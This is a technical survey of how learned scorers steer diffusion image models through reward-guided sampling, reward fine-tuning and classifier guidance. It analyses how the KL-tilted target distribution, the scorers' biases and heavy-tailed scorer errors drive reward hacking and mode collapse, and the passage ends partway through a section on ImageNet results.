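# Reward-guided sampling and reward fine-tuning of diffusion models, and whether the pretrained prior limits reward hacking

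## Diffusion models and the learned scorers that steer them

A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, is a neural network that produces images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. After training on enough pictures, it produces new ones that resemble its training set, but some are ugly and some miss half the prompt. Developers therefore often add a second network that rates images, and then look for images with high ratings. Reward-guided sampling does this while the model produces an image. Reward fine-tuning changes the model itself so that it ordinarily produces highly rated images. The rating network makes mistakes, and a search for high ratings tends to find images that it overrates. People often hope that the diffusion model will limit this, since most of what it produces looks like a real picture. Whether it does depends on what each network has learned.

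### Noising and denoising

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM), set out the recipe on which most later work builds. Take a training image x_0 and add a small amount of Gaussian noise, then a little more, for 1000 steps. Sums of Gaussian noise are again Gaussian, so one can jump straight to any step t:

x_t = √a_t · x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · ε

Here ε is standard Gaussian noise, with one number per pixel value, and a_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Ho and colleagues increase the variance of the noise added at each step from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. With those values, √a_t ends at about 0.006, so less than one percent of the image's amplitude remains.

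Only the reverse process, which removes the noise, is learned. A network ε_θ, the denoiser, takes the noisy image x_t and the step t and estimates the noise ε. Each training iteration samples an image, a step and some noise, mixes the image and noise using the formula above, and adjusts the weights to reduce ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². In a text-to-image model, the denoiser also takes the prompt c as input.

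The denoiser cannot be exactly right, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. The estimate with the least squared error is the average of the noise over all those possibilities, and this average has a second meaning. Write p_t for the distribution of images noised to step t. Then

∇ log p_t(x_t) = −E[ε | x_t] / √(1 − a_t)

The left side is the gradient of the log density, which statisticians call the score. A trained denoiser therefore gives, up to a scaling factor, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. This score does not measure image quality. In this report, a scorer is a learned function that rates images, and its output is a reward, r(x).

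Ho and colleagues dropped the weights that would have made their loss a proper bound on the likelihood of the data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this cut the FID (a distance between generated and real images, lower being better) from 13.51 to 3.17, while the likelihood became slightly worse. They also found that most of the information in the model's likelihood describes details too fine to perceive. An image's probability under the model is therefore not quite the same as how natural it looks, and a method that holds a search to "likely" images controls probability more directly than natural appearance.

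### Random and deterministic samplers

To generate an image, start from pure noise and work backward. At each step the denoiser's output gives a provisional estimate of the finished image,

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a_t) · ε_θ) / √a_t

and the sampler then moves to a slightly less noisy image:

x_{t−1} = √a_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − a_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε_θ + σ_t · z

The last term adds fresh noise z, scaled by σ_t. One positive value of σ_t gives the DDPM sampler, where two runs from the same starting noise produce different images. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM), showed that the same trained network also works with other values, including σ_t = 0, which makes the final image a fixed function of the starting noise. Generating 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels with a DDPM took about 20 hours on one graphics card. DDIM can skip steps, which made it 10 to 50 times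 faster.

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, took the limit of infinitely many small steps. Noising becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE), dx = f(x,t) dt + g(t) dw, where w is Brownian motion. Two processes undo it, one random and one an ordinary differential equation (ODE):

dx = [f − g² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt + g dw̄

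dx = [f − ½ g² ∇ log p_t(x)] dt

The score is the only unknown in either process. At every moment the two processes have the same distribution over images, though individual paths differ. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that this holds for an exact score and exact integration. Real samplers approximate both. With 1000 steps on CIFAR-10, the SDE paper reports an FID of 3.24 for the random sampler and 3.59 for the deterministic one under DDPM-style noise. Under a second noise schedule, whose variance keeps growing, the FIDs were 4.98 and 15.41, respectively.

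The choice of sampler also affects how a reward can be used. With a random sampler, each denoising step is a draw from a known Gaussian, so reinforcement learning can treat the step as a decision and make it more or less probable. A deterministic sampler ties each image to one starting noise, which a search can adjust, and makes it possible to compute the likelihood of any given image.

Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, which *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The network predicts a velocity instead of the noise. In the notation of *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-space Diffusion* (2026), x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t ε with t running from 0 to 1, the velocity is v = ε − x_0, and sampling follows the predicted velocity from t = 1 back to t = 0. The path from each training image to its noise is straight, but the network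 learns an average over many such paths, and that average need not be straight.

Steering changes little when the network predicts a velocity, because the score can be computed from the velocity in closed form. *Score-Regularized Joint Sampling with Importance Weights for Flow Matching* (2025) relies on this conversion; for the straight path above, the score is −(x_t + (1 − t) v) / t. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) gives the general relation, v = f − ½ g² ∇ log p_t, which is the right-hand side of the ODE. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) treats the denoising, score and velocity views as descriptions of the same evolution from noise to data. Whichever form the network takes, its finished images follow the pretrained distribution, p_ref, before any reward is applied.

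### The scorers and their training data

The oldest scorer still in wide use is the LAION aesthetic predictor, which Schuhmann (2022) released in *LAION-Aesthetics* on behalf of a nonprofit that assembles open image datasets. It rates an image by applying a very small linear model to the image's vector from CLIP, an OpenAI network that maps images and texts to vectors in a shared space. It does not use the prompt. Schuhmann fitted the second version to people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked an image. The data were 176,000 ratings of AI-generated pictures, 15,000 logos, and 250,000 photographs from the contest site dpchallenge.com. Larger networks fitted the ratings slightly better, but Schuhmann kept the linear one because its rankings looked best to him.

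In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) ran the predictor on about 330,000 works of art. The median score was 7.09 for Edouard Cortes, a painter of Paris street scenes, 5.51 for Picasso and 4.94 for abstract paintings. None of the 6,191 images in the Metropolitan Museum's department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Taylor and colleagues traced the ratings used to train the predictor mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. These are all real pictures, so the bias is present before any optimizer exploits the predictor.

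The predictor also helped select the training data for a model it now steers. According to Schuhmann, the developers of the first Stable Diffusion trained it on web images that the predictor rated 5 or higher, about 600 million in all. Only about 625,000 of these, roughly one in a thousand, are rated 6.5 or higher. For that model, the prior and the scorer are therefore not independent checks on each other, and optimizing for very high ratings soon moves samples away from most of the images the model learned from.

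Later scorers take both the image and the prompt, and their makers fit them to comparisons instead of ratings. A person sees two images for one prompt c and picks the better, x_w, over the worse, x_l. The usual model of such choices, due to Bradley and Terry, is

P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

where σ is the logistic function, and training raises the probability of the choices that people made. Only differences matter in this formula, so a reward of 3 means nothing on its own. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all work this way on top of CLIP-type networks. HPSv3 starts from a much larger vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also accepts images.

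A VLM can serve as a judge without any preference data. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether a picture was a good image of the prompt and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. They compared it with the fitted scorers on held-out human choices from ImageRewardDB, the dataset used to train ImageReward, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

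| Scorer | Input | Human judgments used in fitting | Agreement with held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | image | ratings of AI images, logos and contest photographs | not tested |
| ImageReward | image and prompt | ImageRewardDB, about 130,000 pairs | 65.1% |
| PickScore | image and prompt | Pick-a-Pic, choices by users of a web application | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | image and prompt | Human Preference Dataset v2, pairwise choices | 65.7% |
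| HPSv3 | image and prompt | more than a million pairs | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, asked directly | image and prompt | no preference pairs | 56.6% |

Agreement of two in three is modest, although people also disagree with one another about pictures. A test by Su and colleagues is more informative. They held the image fixed and had each scorer choose between a correct and an incorrect description. On spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 scored between 50% and 52%, about what guessing would give. These rewards therefore barely penalize an image with the objects in the wrong places. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but the VLM from which it started had scored 97.0%, so fitting it to preferences had made it less accurate. Su and colleagues blame the preference data, because the two images in a pair usually differ in style and flaws as well as content,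 and a scorer can predict most choices from looks alone.

The newest scorers write out their reasoning before they give a score. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) had annotators score images for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 5 in half-point steps, with 15 to 20 worked examples for each level. A reasoning VLM with 27 billion parameters agreed with human preferences 89.6% of the time, but this was on the team's own test set, so the figure is not comparable with those above. Such a scorer is slow, and its written reasoning is awkward to differentiate through. The team therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce its scores without the reasoning, and this smaller model agreed with human preferences 88.6% of the time.

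Rule-based rewards don't depend on human taste. GenEval, a benchmark of prompts that specify objects, counts, colors and positions, runs an object detector on the image and checks the result against the prompt. An optical character recognition (OCR) reward reads the text in the image and compares it with the text requested. Both check for a definite right answer, unlike aesthetic scorers. They are also narrow, since an ugly picture with three detectable apples passes a test for three apples. The rule is fixed, but it is applied to the output of a detector or text reader, which is itself a trained network with blind spots.

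### Why a high reward can mean little

Without a diffusion model, one can maximize the reward r(x) directly by gradient ascent on the pixels, repeating x ← x + η ∇r(x) with a small step size η. When the reward is an image classifier's score for a target class, the classifier soon assigns the image to that class with near certainty, but to a person the image looks like colored static or scraps of texture. A 512 by 512 color image has 786,432 pixel values, so tiny changes to each, all in the direction that raises the score, add up to a large change in the output. The classifier's training did not prevent this because it included no images like these.

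The same holds for scorers. Their ratings are supported by evidence only near the pictures that people judged, and are extrapolated everywhere else. The LAION predictor, for example, is a linear function of the CLIP vector, so its score rises forever in one direction, whether or not any sensible picture lies that way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao et al., 2024) describes the same failure in fine-tuned diffusion models, where unfamiliar samples mislead the optimization and the true reward ends up low.

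This failure is reward hacking: the optimized reward rises while the quality that it was meant to measure falls. Let u(x) be the true quality, and let p_0 and p_1 be the model's output distributions before and after optimization. Then reward hacking means

E_{p_1}[r(x)] > E_{p_0}[r(x)] while E_{p_1}[u(x)] < E_{p_0}[u(x)]

Nobody can compute u, so researchers substitute human ratings or a held-out scorer, one that the optimization did not use.

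Mode collapse is a separate problem, a loss of variety in which different random seeds, or even different prompts, give nearly the same picture. If φ(x) is a feature vector for an image, such as its CLIP vector, one can measure variety as

V(p) = E‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖², with x and x′ drawn independently from p

and collapse means that V falls toward zero. A perfect scorer would not prevent it. If the only goal is a high average reward, the best possible model for a prompt produces the single top-rated image every time.

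The usual remedy for both is a cost on leaving the pretrained distribution, and the usual cost is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same image:

KL(p_θ || p_ref) = E_{p_θ}[log(p_θ(x) / p_ref(x))]

The divergence is averaged over samples from the tuned model p_θ, and the order of p_θ and p_ref matters. Suppose the pretrained model draws cats and dogs equally often, and the tuned model draws only the cats, otherwise unchanged. KL(p_θ || p_ref) is then log 2, about 0.69, which is a small penalty for losing half the variety. If the tuned model instead produces images to which p_ref gives almost no probability, the divergence can grow without limit. In the opposite order, KL(p_ref || p_θ) is infinite when the dogs are missing but barely changes when the tuned model adds a few strange images. The commonly used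 penalty is KL(p_θ || p_ref), called the reverse KL, which is better suited to keeping out strange images than to preserving variety.

### Frozen weights or changed weights

A reward can guide sampling without changing the pretrained model's weights. The simplest method, best-of-n, generates n images and keeps the one with the highest reward. Other methods adjust the starting noise or steer each denoising step toward higher reward. All of these methods require extra computation for every image.

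The alternative is to put the reward into training. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on new images with the same denoising loss. Reward fine-tuning instead changes the weights to maximize E[r(x)] − β KL(p_θ || p_ref), where β sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the pretrained distribution p_ref. The exact solution is the tilted distribution, which is p_ref reweighted by exp(r(x)/β). Sampling from the tuned model takes no more compute than before, but the tuned network no longer preserves p_ref intact, so measuring the KL penalty requires a copy of the original weights or some equivalent.

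Su and colleagues trained a scorer partly on pairs with the same image but different prompts, then used it for both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n selection improved GenEval results by 4.0% on average, and reinforcement learning improved them by 5.5%. Neither method optimized GenEval directly, so the gains are decent evidence that objects and their arrangement improved, but GenEval doesn't measure whether the images also became duller or more alike.

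## The distribution that reward-seeking under a prior aims at

Maximizing reward under a KL penalty has an exact solution, the tilted distribution, and one can work out its properties without training a model. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) treats it as the standard target both for steering a frozen diffusion model and for fine-tuning one. Practical methods only approximate this target, but it still matters because if it consists mostly of images that exploit the scorer, a better optimizer will produce more of them.

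### Deriving the tilted distribution

Fix a prompt, and treat the set of possible images as finite, which it is on a computer. The task is to find the probabilities p(x) that maximize

J(p) = Σ p(x) r(x) − β Σ p(x) log(p(x) / p_ref(x))

while adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the usual derivation. Add a term λ(Σ p(x) − 1) for the constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of one image, and set the result to zero:

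r(x) − β [log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every image, this rearranges to

log p(x) = log p_ref(x) + r(x)/β + constant

Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

p*(x) = p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p_ref(x) exp(r(x)/β)

So far this shows only that J is flat at p*. To see that p* is the maximum, solve the last formula for the reward, r(x) = β log(p*(x) / p_ref(x)) + β log Z, and put that into J. The p_ref terms cancel:

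J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p || p*)

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So p* is the only distribution that maximizes J, and raising J always means moving closer to p* in reverse KL. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that when KL-penalized training loses variety, it is often because the training is correctly approaching a target that has little variety.

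### Strong and weak penalties

When β is very large, exp(r(x)/β) is close to 1 for every image and p* is almost the pretrained distribution. As β shrinks toward zero, the weight of the top-scoring image relative to every other grows without limit, so p* ends up putting all its probability on the highest-scoring image that the pretrained model can produce at all. If several images tie for the top score, they keep their relative proportions under p_ref.

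Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove the matching result for training with no penalty. The distribution with the highest average reward is a Dirac delta, which puts all the probability on the highest-scoring image. This is because moving probability there from any lower-scoring image raises the average. If several images tie for the highest score, any mixture of them is optimal. The lemma assumes a model that can represent every distribution, which a real network cannot, although Jena and colleagues also saw severe loss of variety in practice.

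Their lemma, which they call the inevitability of reward hacking, establishes only that collapse onto a few images occurs for any r, even a perfect one. They use "reward hacking" to mean this collapse, and conclude that deficiencies in existing scorers are not the cause. That conclusion goes further than the proof, because the scorer still determines whether the surviving image is excellent or colored static.

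Earlier researchers had used dropout to randomly disable more than 95% of the scorer during fine-tuning, hoping to make it harder to exploit, but the model still collapsed. Jena and colleagues point out that averaging over the random choices gives another fixed scorer, with its own highest-scoring image. This explains the collapse, but the averaged scorer could still have fewer or milder errors than the original.

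*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same diagnosis for reinforcement learning in general. Maximizing average reward pushes the model toward collapse, and a KL penalty only opposes that push, so its effect depends on its strength. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any positive penalty keeps the probability of every output the pretrained model could produce above zero, and presents this as a guarantee against mode collapse, but that probability can be as low as one in a billion. In a model of language-model training with unreliable rewards, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that any positive penalty weight β stops bad outputs from taking over completely, but their share can approach 100% as β approaches zero.

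### A rare exploit

This can happen quickly. Suppose, for example, that 90% of a pretrained model's images are ordinary and score 5, 9.99% are good and score 6, and 0.01% exploit the scorer and score 10. The first two scores are correct, but the exploits deserve a 2. Each class's share under p* is its pretrained share times exp(score/β), divided by the sum of these products over all three classes.

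| | Ordinary | Good | Exploits | Mean score | Mean true quality | KL from pretrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 5.10 | 5.10 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 75.9% | 22.9% | 1.3% | 5.29 | 5.19 | 0.12 |
| β = 0.5 | 23.4% | 19.2% | 57.3% | 8.06 | 3.47 | 4.8 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.002% | 0.01% | 99.99% | 10.00 | 2.00 | 9.2 |

At β = 1, the share of good images more than doubles and true quality rises a little, as a developer would want. Halving β makes most of the images exploits. The mean score rises by almost three points, while true quality falls well below that of the pretrained model. Reward hacking can therefore occur even at the exact optimum of a KL-penalized objective.

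The KL column levels off at 9.2 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms) because the exploits had probability 1/10,000 under the prior, and log 10,000 is about 9.2. In general, moving all of the probability into a class that had probability q produces a KL of only log(1/q) nats. A limit on KL therefore prevents a class of exploits from taking all of the probability only if log(1/q) for that class exceeds the limit.

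The ratio of two images' probabilities under p* explains the whole table, and Z drops out of it:

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = [p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)] · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

If the pretrained model gives an image zero probability, no reward can raise that probability. This protection is limited, because a diffusion model starts from Gaussian noise and a random sampler adds more at each step, so very few images have zero probability. The prior can also hold back good outputs. *SAGE* (2026), which deals with reasoning in language models, treats it as a defect that correct but improbable solutions stay improbable.

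If two images are equally likely under the pretrained model, their relative probability in the target distribution depends only on their scores. At β = 0.01, a score gap of 0.1 makes one image about 22,000 times more probable than the other. If two images have equal scores, their relative probability is the same as under the prior, whatever β is. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore propose adding a bonus to the reward of good but rare outputs, just large enough to make them as probable as common good ones. This method identifies good outputs by their high scores, so with a flawed scorer the bonus would also go to rare exploits.

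In the remaining case, the exploit is rarer than an alternative but scores higher. It becomes more common than the alternative once its score advantage divided by β exceeds the log of how many times rarer it is. In the example, exploits are 9,000 times rarer than ordinary images and score 5 points more, so they become more common when 5/β exceeds 9.1, or when β is below about 0.55. Because rarity enters only through its logarithm, a pretrained model that produced exploits 10,000 times less often would lower this threshold only to about 0.27. Halving the exploit's score advantage, by reducing its score from 10 to 7.5, would have about the same effect.

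These thresholds depend on the scorer's units, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. No value of β is therefore safe for every scorer, and Uehara and colleagues advise choosing it to suit the task.

### When the scorer's errors have no limit

The exploit in the example had a fixed advantage of 5 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors that can be arbitrarily large. The reward is modeled as true quality plus an error, r(x) = u(x) + e(x), and the outcome depends on how fast extreme errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding s shrinks more slowly than every exponential, that is, if e^{ks} · P(value > s) grows without limit as s increases, for every k > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed and Gaussians are not.

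Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the pretrained model, some tuned model has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the pretrained model. The construction raises the total probability of outputs with reward above a threshold t to c/t. These outputs then add at least c to the average, however high t is. The resulting KL divergence is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)), which goes to zero as t grows because the tail is heavy.

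For instance, suppose the chance of a reward above s is 1/s³. Rewards above 10,000 then occur once in a trillion outputs. Raising their frequency to once in a thousand adds more than 10 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the prior of only about 0.02 nats. For rewards above one million, a frequency of once in 100,000 gives the same gain, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. Nearly all outputs are unchanged, so if true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, its average barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For the tilted distribution, Z is infinite for every β, so p* does not exist and the penalized objective has no maximum.

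The theorem shows that such models exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find them. They also show that the problem extends beyond KL regularization. If the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, keeping only outputs with a reward above a threshold and raising that threshold leaves average quality no better than before.

Their positive result requires error and quality to be both light-tailed and independent of each other under the pretrained model. Average quality then grows without limit as β goes to zero, assuming quality itself has no upper limit. Independence matters most because it lets exp(r/β) split into exp(u/β) · exp(e/β), so the tilt acts on quality exactly as it would with a perfect scorer.

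Real scorers are unlikely to satisfy this condition, because their errors depend on what is in the picture. In the three-class example, the error is zero except on bad images, and the prior fails to prevent reward hacking even though no score exceeds 10. A scorer can also fail when it is right on average at each level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer whose errors are Gaussian and large for middling outputs, and zero for the rest. Selecting for ever higher scores then favors middling outputs with large positive errors, and quality stops improving.

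In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study the case where error and quality are related. When the two are jointly Gaussian and quality varies more than error, the average quality of outputs scoring above m is roughly m · Cov(u, r) / Var(r), which keeps rising with m. Selection therefore still helps, even though the correlation between score and quality within the selected group approaches zero as m grows. However, joint Gaussianity is a strong assumption, and it excludes the scorer with uneven errors just described.

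In their other case, the error follows a power law and large errors tend to occur on low-quality outputs. Stronger selection then drives quality to its minimum, below where it started, which is worse than any outcome in Kwa and colleagues' theorems. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) had likewise found that when a power-law error has a thicker tail than quality, the two become negatively correlated among the top-scoring outputs.

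Whether actual scorers have light or heavy tails is an empirical question. Strictly speaking, a finite set of outputs cannot have a heavy-tailed score, but the distribution can look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for text. The larger model's scores were close to Gaussian on 16,000 passages written by a chatbot, and the evidence from random strings of text was also mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot, so producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the chatbot and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. By the rule above, β would have to fall below about 0.002 before such a string dominated the output.

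So the prior defends very well against gibberish, but much less well against exploits that the pretrained model already produces occasionally. Kwa and colleagues tested no image scorers. They note that optimizing light-tailed text scorers can still lower true quality, and they attribute this to dependence between error and quality.

### Reaching the target with a diffusion model

Nothing so far depends on p_ref coming from a diffusion model. To sample from p*, a diffusion sampler has to anticipate the reward while the image is still noisy. The exact correction is to add the gradient of

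V_t(x_t) = log E[exp(r(x_0)/β) | x_t]

to the score at each step, where the average runs over all the clean images that the noisy one could become. According to *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment*, most methods approximate V_t in one of two ways. They rate the denoiser's provisional estimate x̂_0, which is biased when the noise is strong, or they finish many images from x_t and average, which is expensive. Common guidance methods consequently sample from something other than p*.

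Guo, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models*, analyze such approximations in a simplified setting where images with D pixel values lie exactly in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions, d. If one adds the gradient of the reward at the noisy image, and this gradient points straight out of the subspace, the finished sample ends up outside the subspace by an amount that does not go away, even though the denoiser keeps pulling it back. If one instead predicts the finished image with an exact denoiser and differentiates through that prediction, the guidance always points along the subspace, whatever the distribution of images within it.

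Staying in the subspace still leaves the question of how far a sample can move. Guo and colleagues answer it for a smooth, concave reward f and a linear denoiser, which amounts to treating the training images as Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. Repeated guidance brings the average sample to the point that maximizes

f(x) − (λ/2) (x − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − m)

For a Gaussian prior, this point is the peak of the tilted distribution with β = λ. The penalty grows quickly in directions where the training images hardly vary and slowly where they vary a lot, so it would do little to counter a scorer error that favors, say, a common color variation.

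In their theorem, λ has to exceed a constant set by the curvature of f, so guidance alone cannot reach the reward's maximum. Fine-tuning the model on its own guided samples removes this limit, because the distribution that constrains the search shifts with each round. The model then converges to the highest reward in the subspace, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/K after K rounds. Guo and colleagues count this as success, since they take f to be what the user wants. If f is a flawed scorer, the same theorem describes convergence to the image that f scores highest. In a simulation with D = 64 and d = 16, fine-tuning did reach the maximum, but the samples left the region of the training data and errors outside the subspace grew.

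Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, bring in a reward that has to be learned. They fit a scorer to a small set of n₂ rated examples, use it to label a large unrated set, and train a diffusion model that takes the desired reward a as an input. Their main theorem assumes Gaussian data in a d-dimensional subspace and a reward that is linear within it. The shortfall between the requested reward a and the true average reward is then at most the sum of three terms:

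- the scorer's error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n₂ but grows with a;
- the diffusion model's error within the subspace, which, if the data's covariance is known, grows in proportion to a while a is below d and as a² beyond that;
- the loss from samples that fall outside the subspace.

These are upper limits, so they show when the method is safe, not when it must fail. In a simulation with the same setup, true reward at first kept pace with the requested value, then fell as that value increased further.

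Yuan and colleagues also tested the idea on Stable Diffusion, using a true reward that they had constructed and therefore knew exactly. This reward was the output of an image classifier with a random final layer, which happened to favor colorful natural scenes. A second network learned to predict the reward from noisy ratings of CIFAR-10 images and then guided the sampler. As the requested reward rose from 1 to 16, the predicted reward kept rising and the gap between it and the true reward widened. The images became more vivid and then visibly worse. Part of the gap may come from training the second network on small images and applying it to much larger generated ones, but developers also routinely use reward models outside the data they were trained on.

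A follow-up, *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024), trains the diffusion model directly on rated examples instead of fitting a separate scorer. Its error bound still contains a factor that measures how far the requested images lie from the training data.

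## Classifier guidance

In classifier guidance, the scorer is an image classifier, a network that estimates the probability p(y|x) that an image x belongs to a class y, such as "corgi". The reward is log p(y|x). The SDE paper by Song and colleagues had already steered a small CIFAR-10 model this way, and *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) made the method work on large, varied photographs. Classifier guidance is a good first case because a classifier can learn the look-ahead value V_t through ordinary training, while most other guidance methods have to approximate it.

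### From Bayes' rule to a sampler

Bayes' rule gives the distribution of noisy images whose finished version belongs to class y:

p_t(x_t | y) = p_t(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Take logarithms and differentiate with respect to x_t. The term p(y) does not depend on the image, so it drops out:

∇ log p_t(x_t | y) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The denoiser supplies the first term on the right and the classifier supplies the second. A diffusion model that never saw a label can therefore generate a chosen class with its weights unchanged. Dhariwal and Nichol also multiply the classifier's term by a guidance scale s:

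∇ log p_t(x_t) + s · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

With a random sampler, each step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. If the step is small, log p(y|x) is close to linear over the width of that Gaussian, with some gradient g. Multiplying the Gaussian by p(y|x)^s then adds a linear term to its exponent, and completing the square gives

−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) + s gᵀ(x − μ) = −½ (x − μ − sΣg)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ − sΣg) + constant

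This is the same Gaussian with its mean moved by sΣg. The whole method is a short loop:

1. Choose a class y and a scale s, and draw x_T from pure noise.
2. Run the denoiser on x_t to get μ and Σ.
3. Run the classifier on x_t and backpropagate to get g = ∇ log p(y | x_t), which has one number for each pixel value.
4. Draw x_{t−1} from a Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and variance Σ.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new image, until no noise is left.

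The deterministic DDIM sampler has no Gaussian whose mean can be shifted, so guidance instead replaces the denoiser's noise estimate ε_θ with ε_θ − s √(1 − a_t) · g and leaves the rest of the update unchanged.

### Why the classifier has to see noise

The loop runs the classifier on x_t, which looks like static for much of the process. The classifier must estimate p(y|x_t), the probability that the finished image will belong to class y given the noisy image x_t. This probability is the average of p(y|x_0) over the clean images x_0 that x_t could become, so its logarithm equals V_t for the reward log p(y|x_0) with β = 1. Training the classifier involves adding noise to labeled images, keeping their labels, and using the usual classification loss.

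Dhariwal and Nichol built their classifier from the downsampling half of the denoiser's architecture and trained it on the same noise levels as the diffusion model. For 256×256 images, the classifier had 54 million parameters, compared with 554 million for the diffusion model, and took about 5% as much compute to train.

A classifier trained only on clean images guides sampling much worse than one trained on noisy images. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained the same small network twice to tell whether a celebrity photograph shows a woman, once on clean images and once on noisy ones. The clean-trained classifier's accuracy fell to chance within the first 100 of 400 noise steps. Its gradients also changed erratically between neighboring steps, and using it for guidance disrupted sampling so badly that it produced no usable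 images.

A partial remedy is to give the classifier the denoiser's provisional estimate x̂_0 instead of x_t. This restored most of the accuracy and made the gradients steadier, though not as steady as the noise-trained classifier's. It also takes far more memory, because the gradient has to pass back through the diffusion model at every step. Vaeth and colleagues then averaged the gradients over many steps. With both changes, the clean-trained classifier reached an FID of 13.9 against real images of the target class, better than the noise-trained one at any scale they tried. Still, *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024) proves that guidance from a network without noise training is more sensitive to adversarial gradients, which raise the network's output without adding anything a person would recognize.

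### What a scale above 1 does

Since s · log p(y|x) = log p(y|x)^s, a scale of s sharpens the classifier. Suppose it gives one image a 90% chance of being a corgi and another 50%. Guidance then multiplies the first image's probability relative to the second by 1.8 at s = 1, and by 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, at s = 10. The intended distribution, p_ref(x) p(y|x)^s, is the tilted distribution with reward log p(y|x) and β = 1/s. As s grows, sampling concentrates on images that the classifier assigns to the class with high probability, so the typical image looks more like its class and unusual members of the class become rare.

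Unlike most scorers, this reward has a maximum. No image can score above log 1 = 0, and a clear photograph of a corgi already scores close to that. If the classifier assigns the photograph a probability of 90%, then at s = 10 guidance can raise the probability of an adversarial image relative to the photograph by at most a factor of (1/0.9)¹⁰, or about 2.9. That is hardly enough to overcome a prior that makes such images thousands of times rarer. This may partly explain why Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the scale tenfold without producing adversarial examples.

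The argument applies to the intended distribution, which the sampler only approximates when s is above 1. The correct look-ahead value is log E[p(y|x_0)^s | x_t], but the loop uses s · log E[p(y|x_0) | x_t]. For example, if a noisy image is equally likely to become an unmistakable corgi or an unmistakable cat, the correct value for either class is log ½ at every s. At s = 10 the loop uses ten times that value, so it pushes much too hard to settle the class while the image is still vague.

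### Results on ImageNet

In 2021, the best image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Diffusion models lacked the simple control that GANs had for trading variety for better individual images. Dhariwal and Nichol, at OpenAI, tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At each resolution, they added guidance to a diffusion model that already received the class label as an input.

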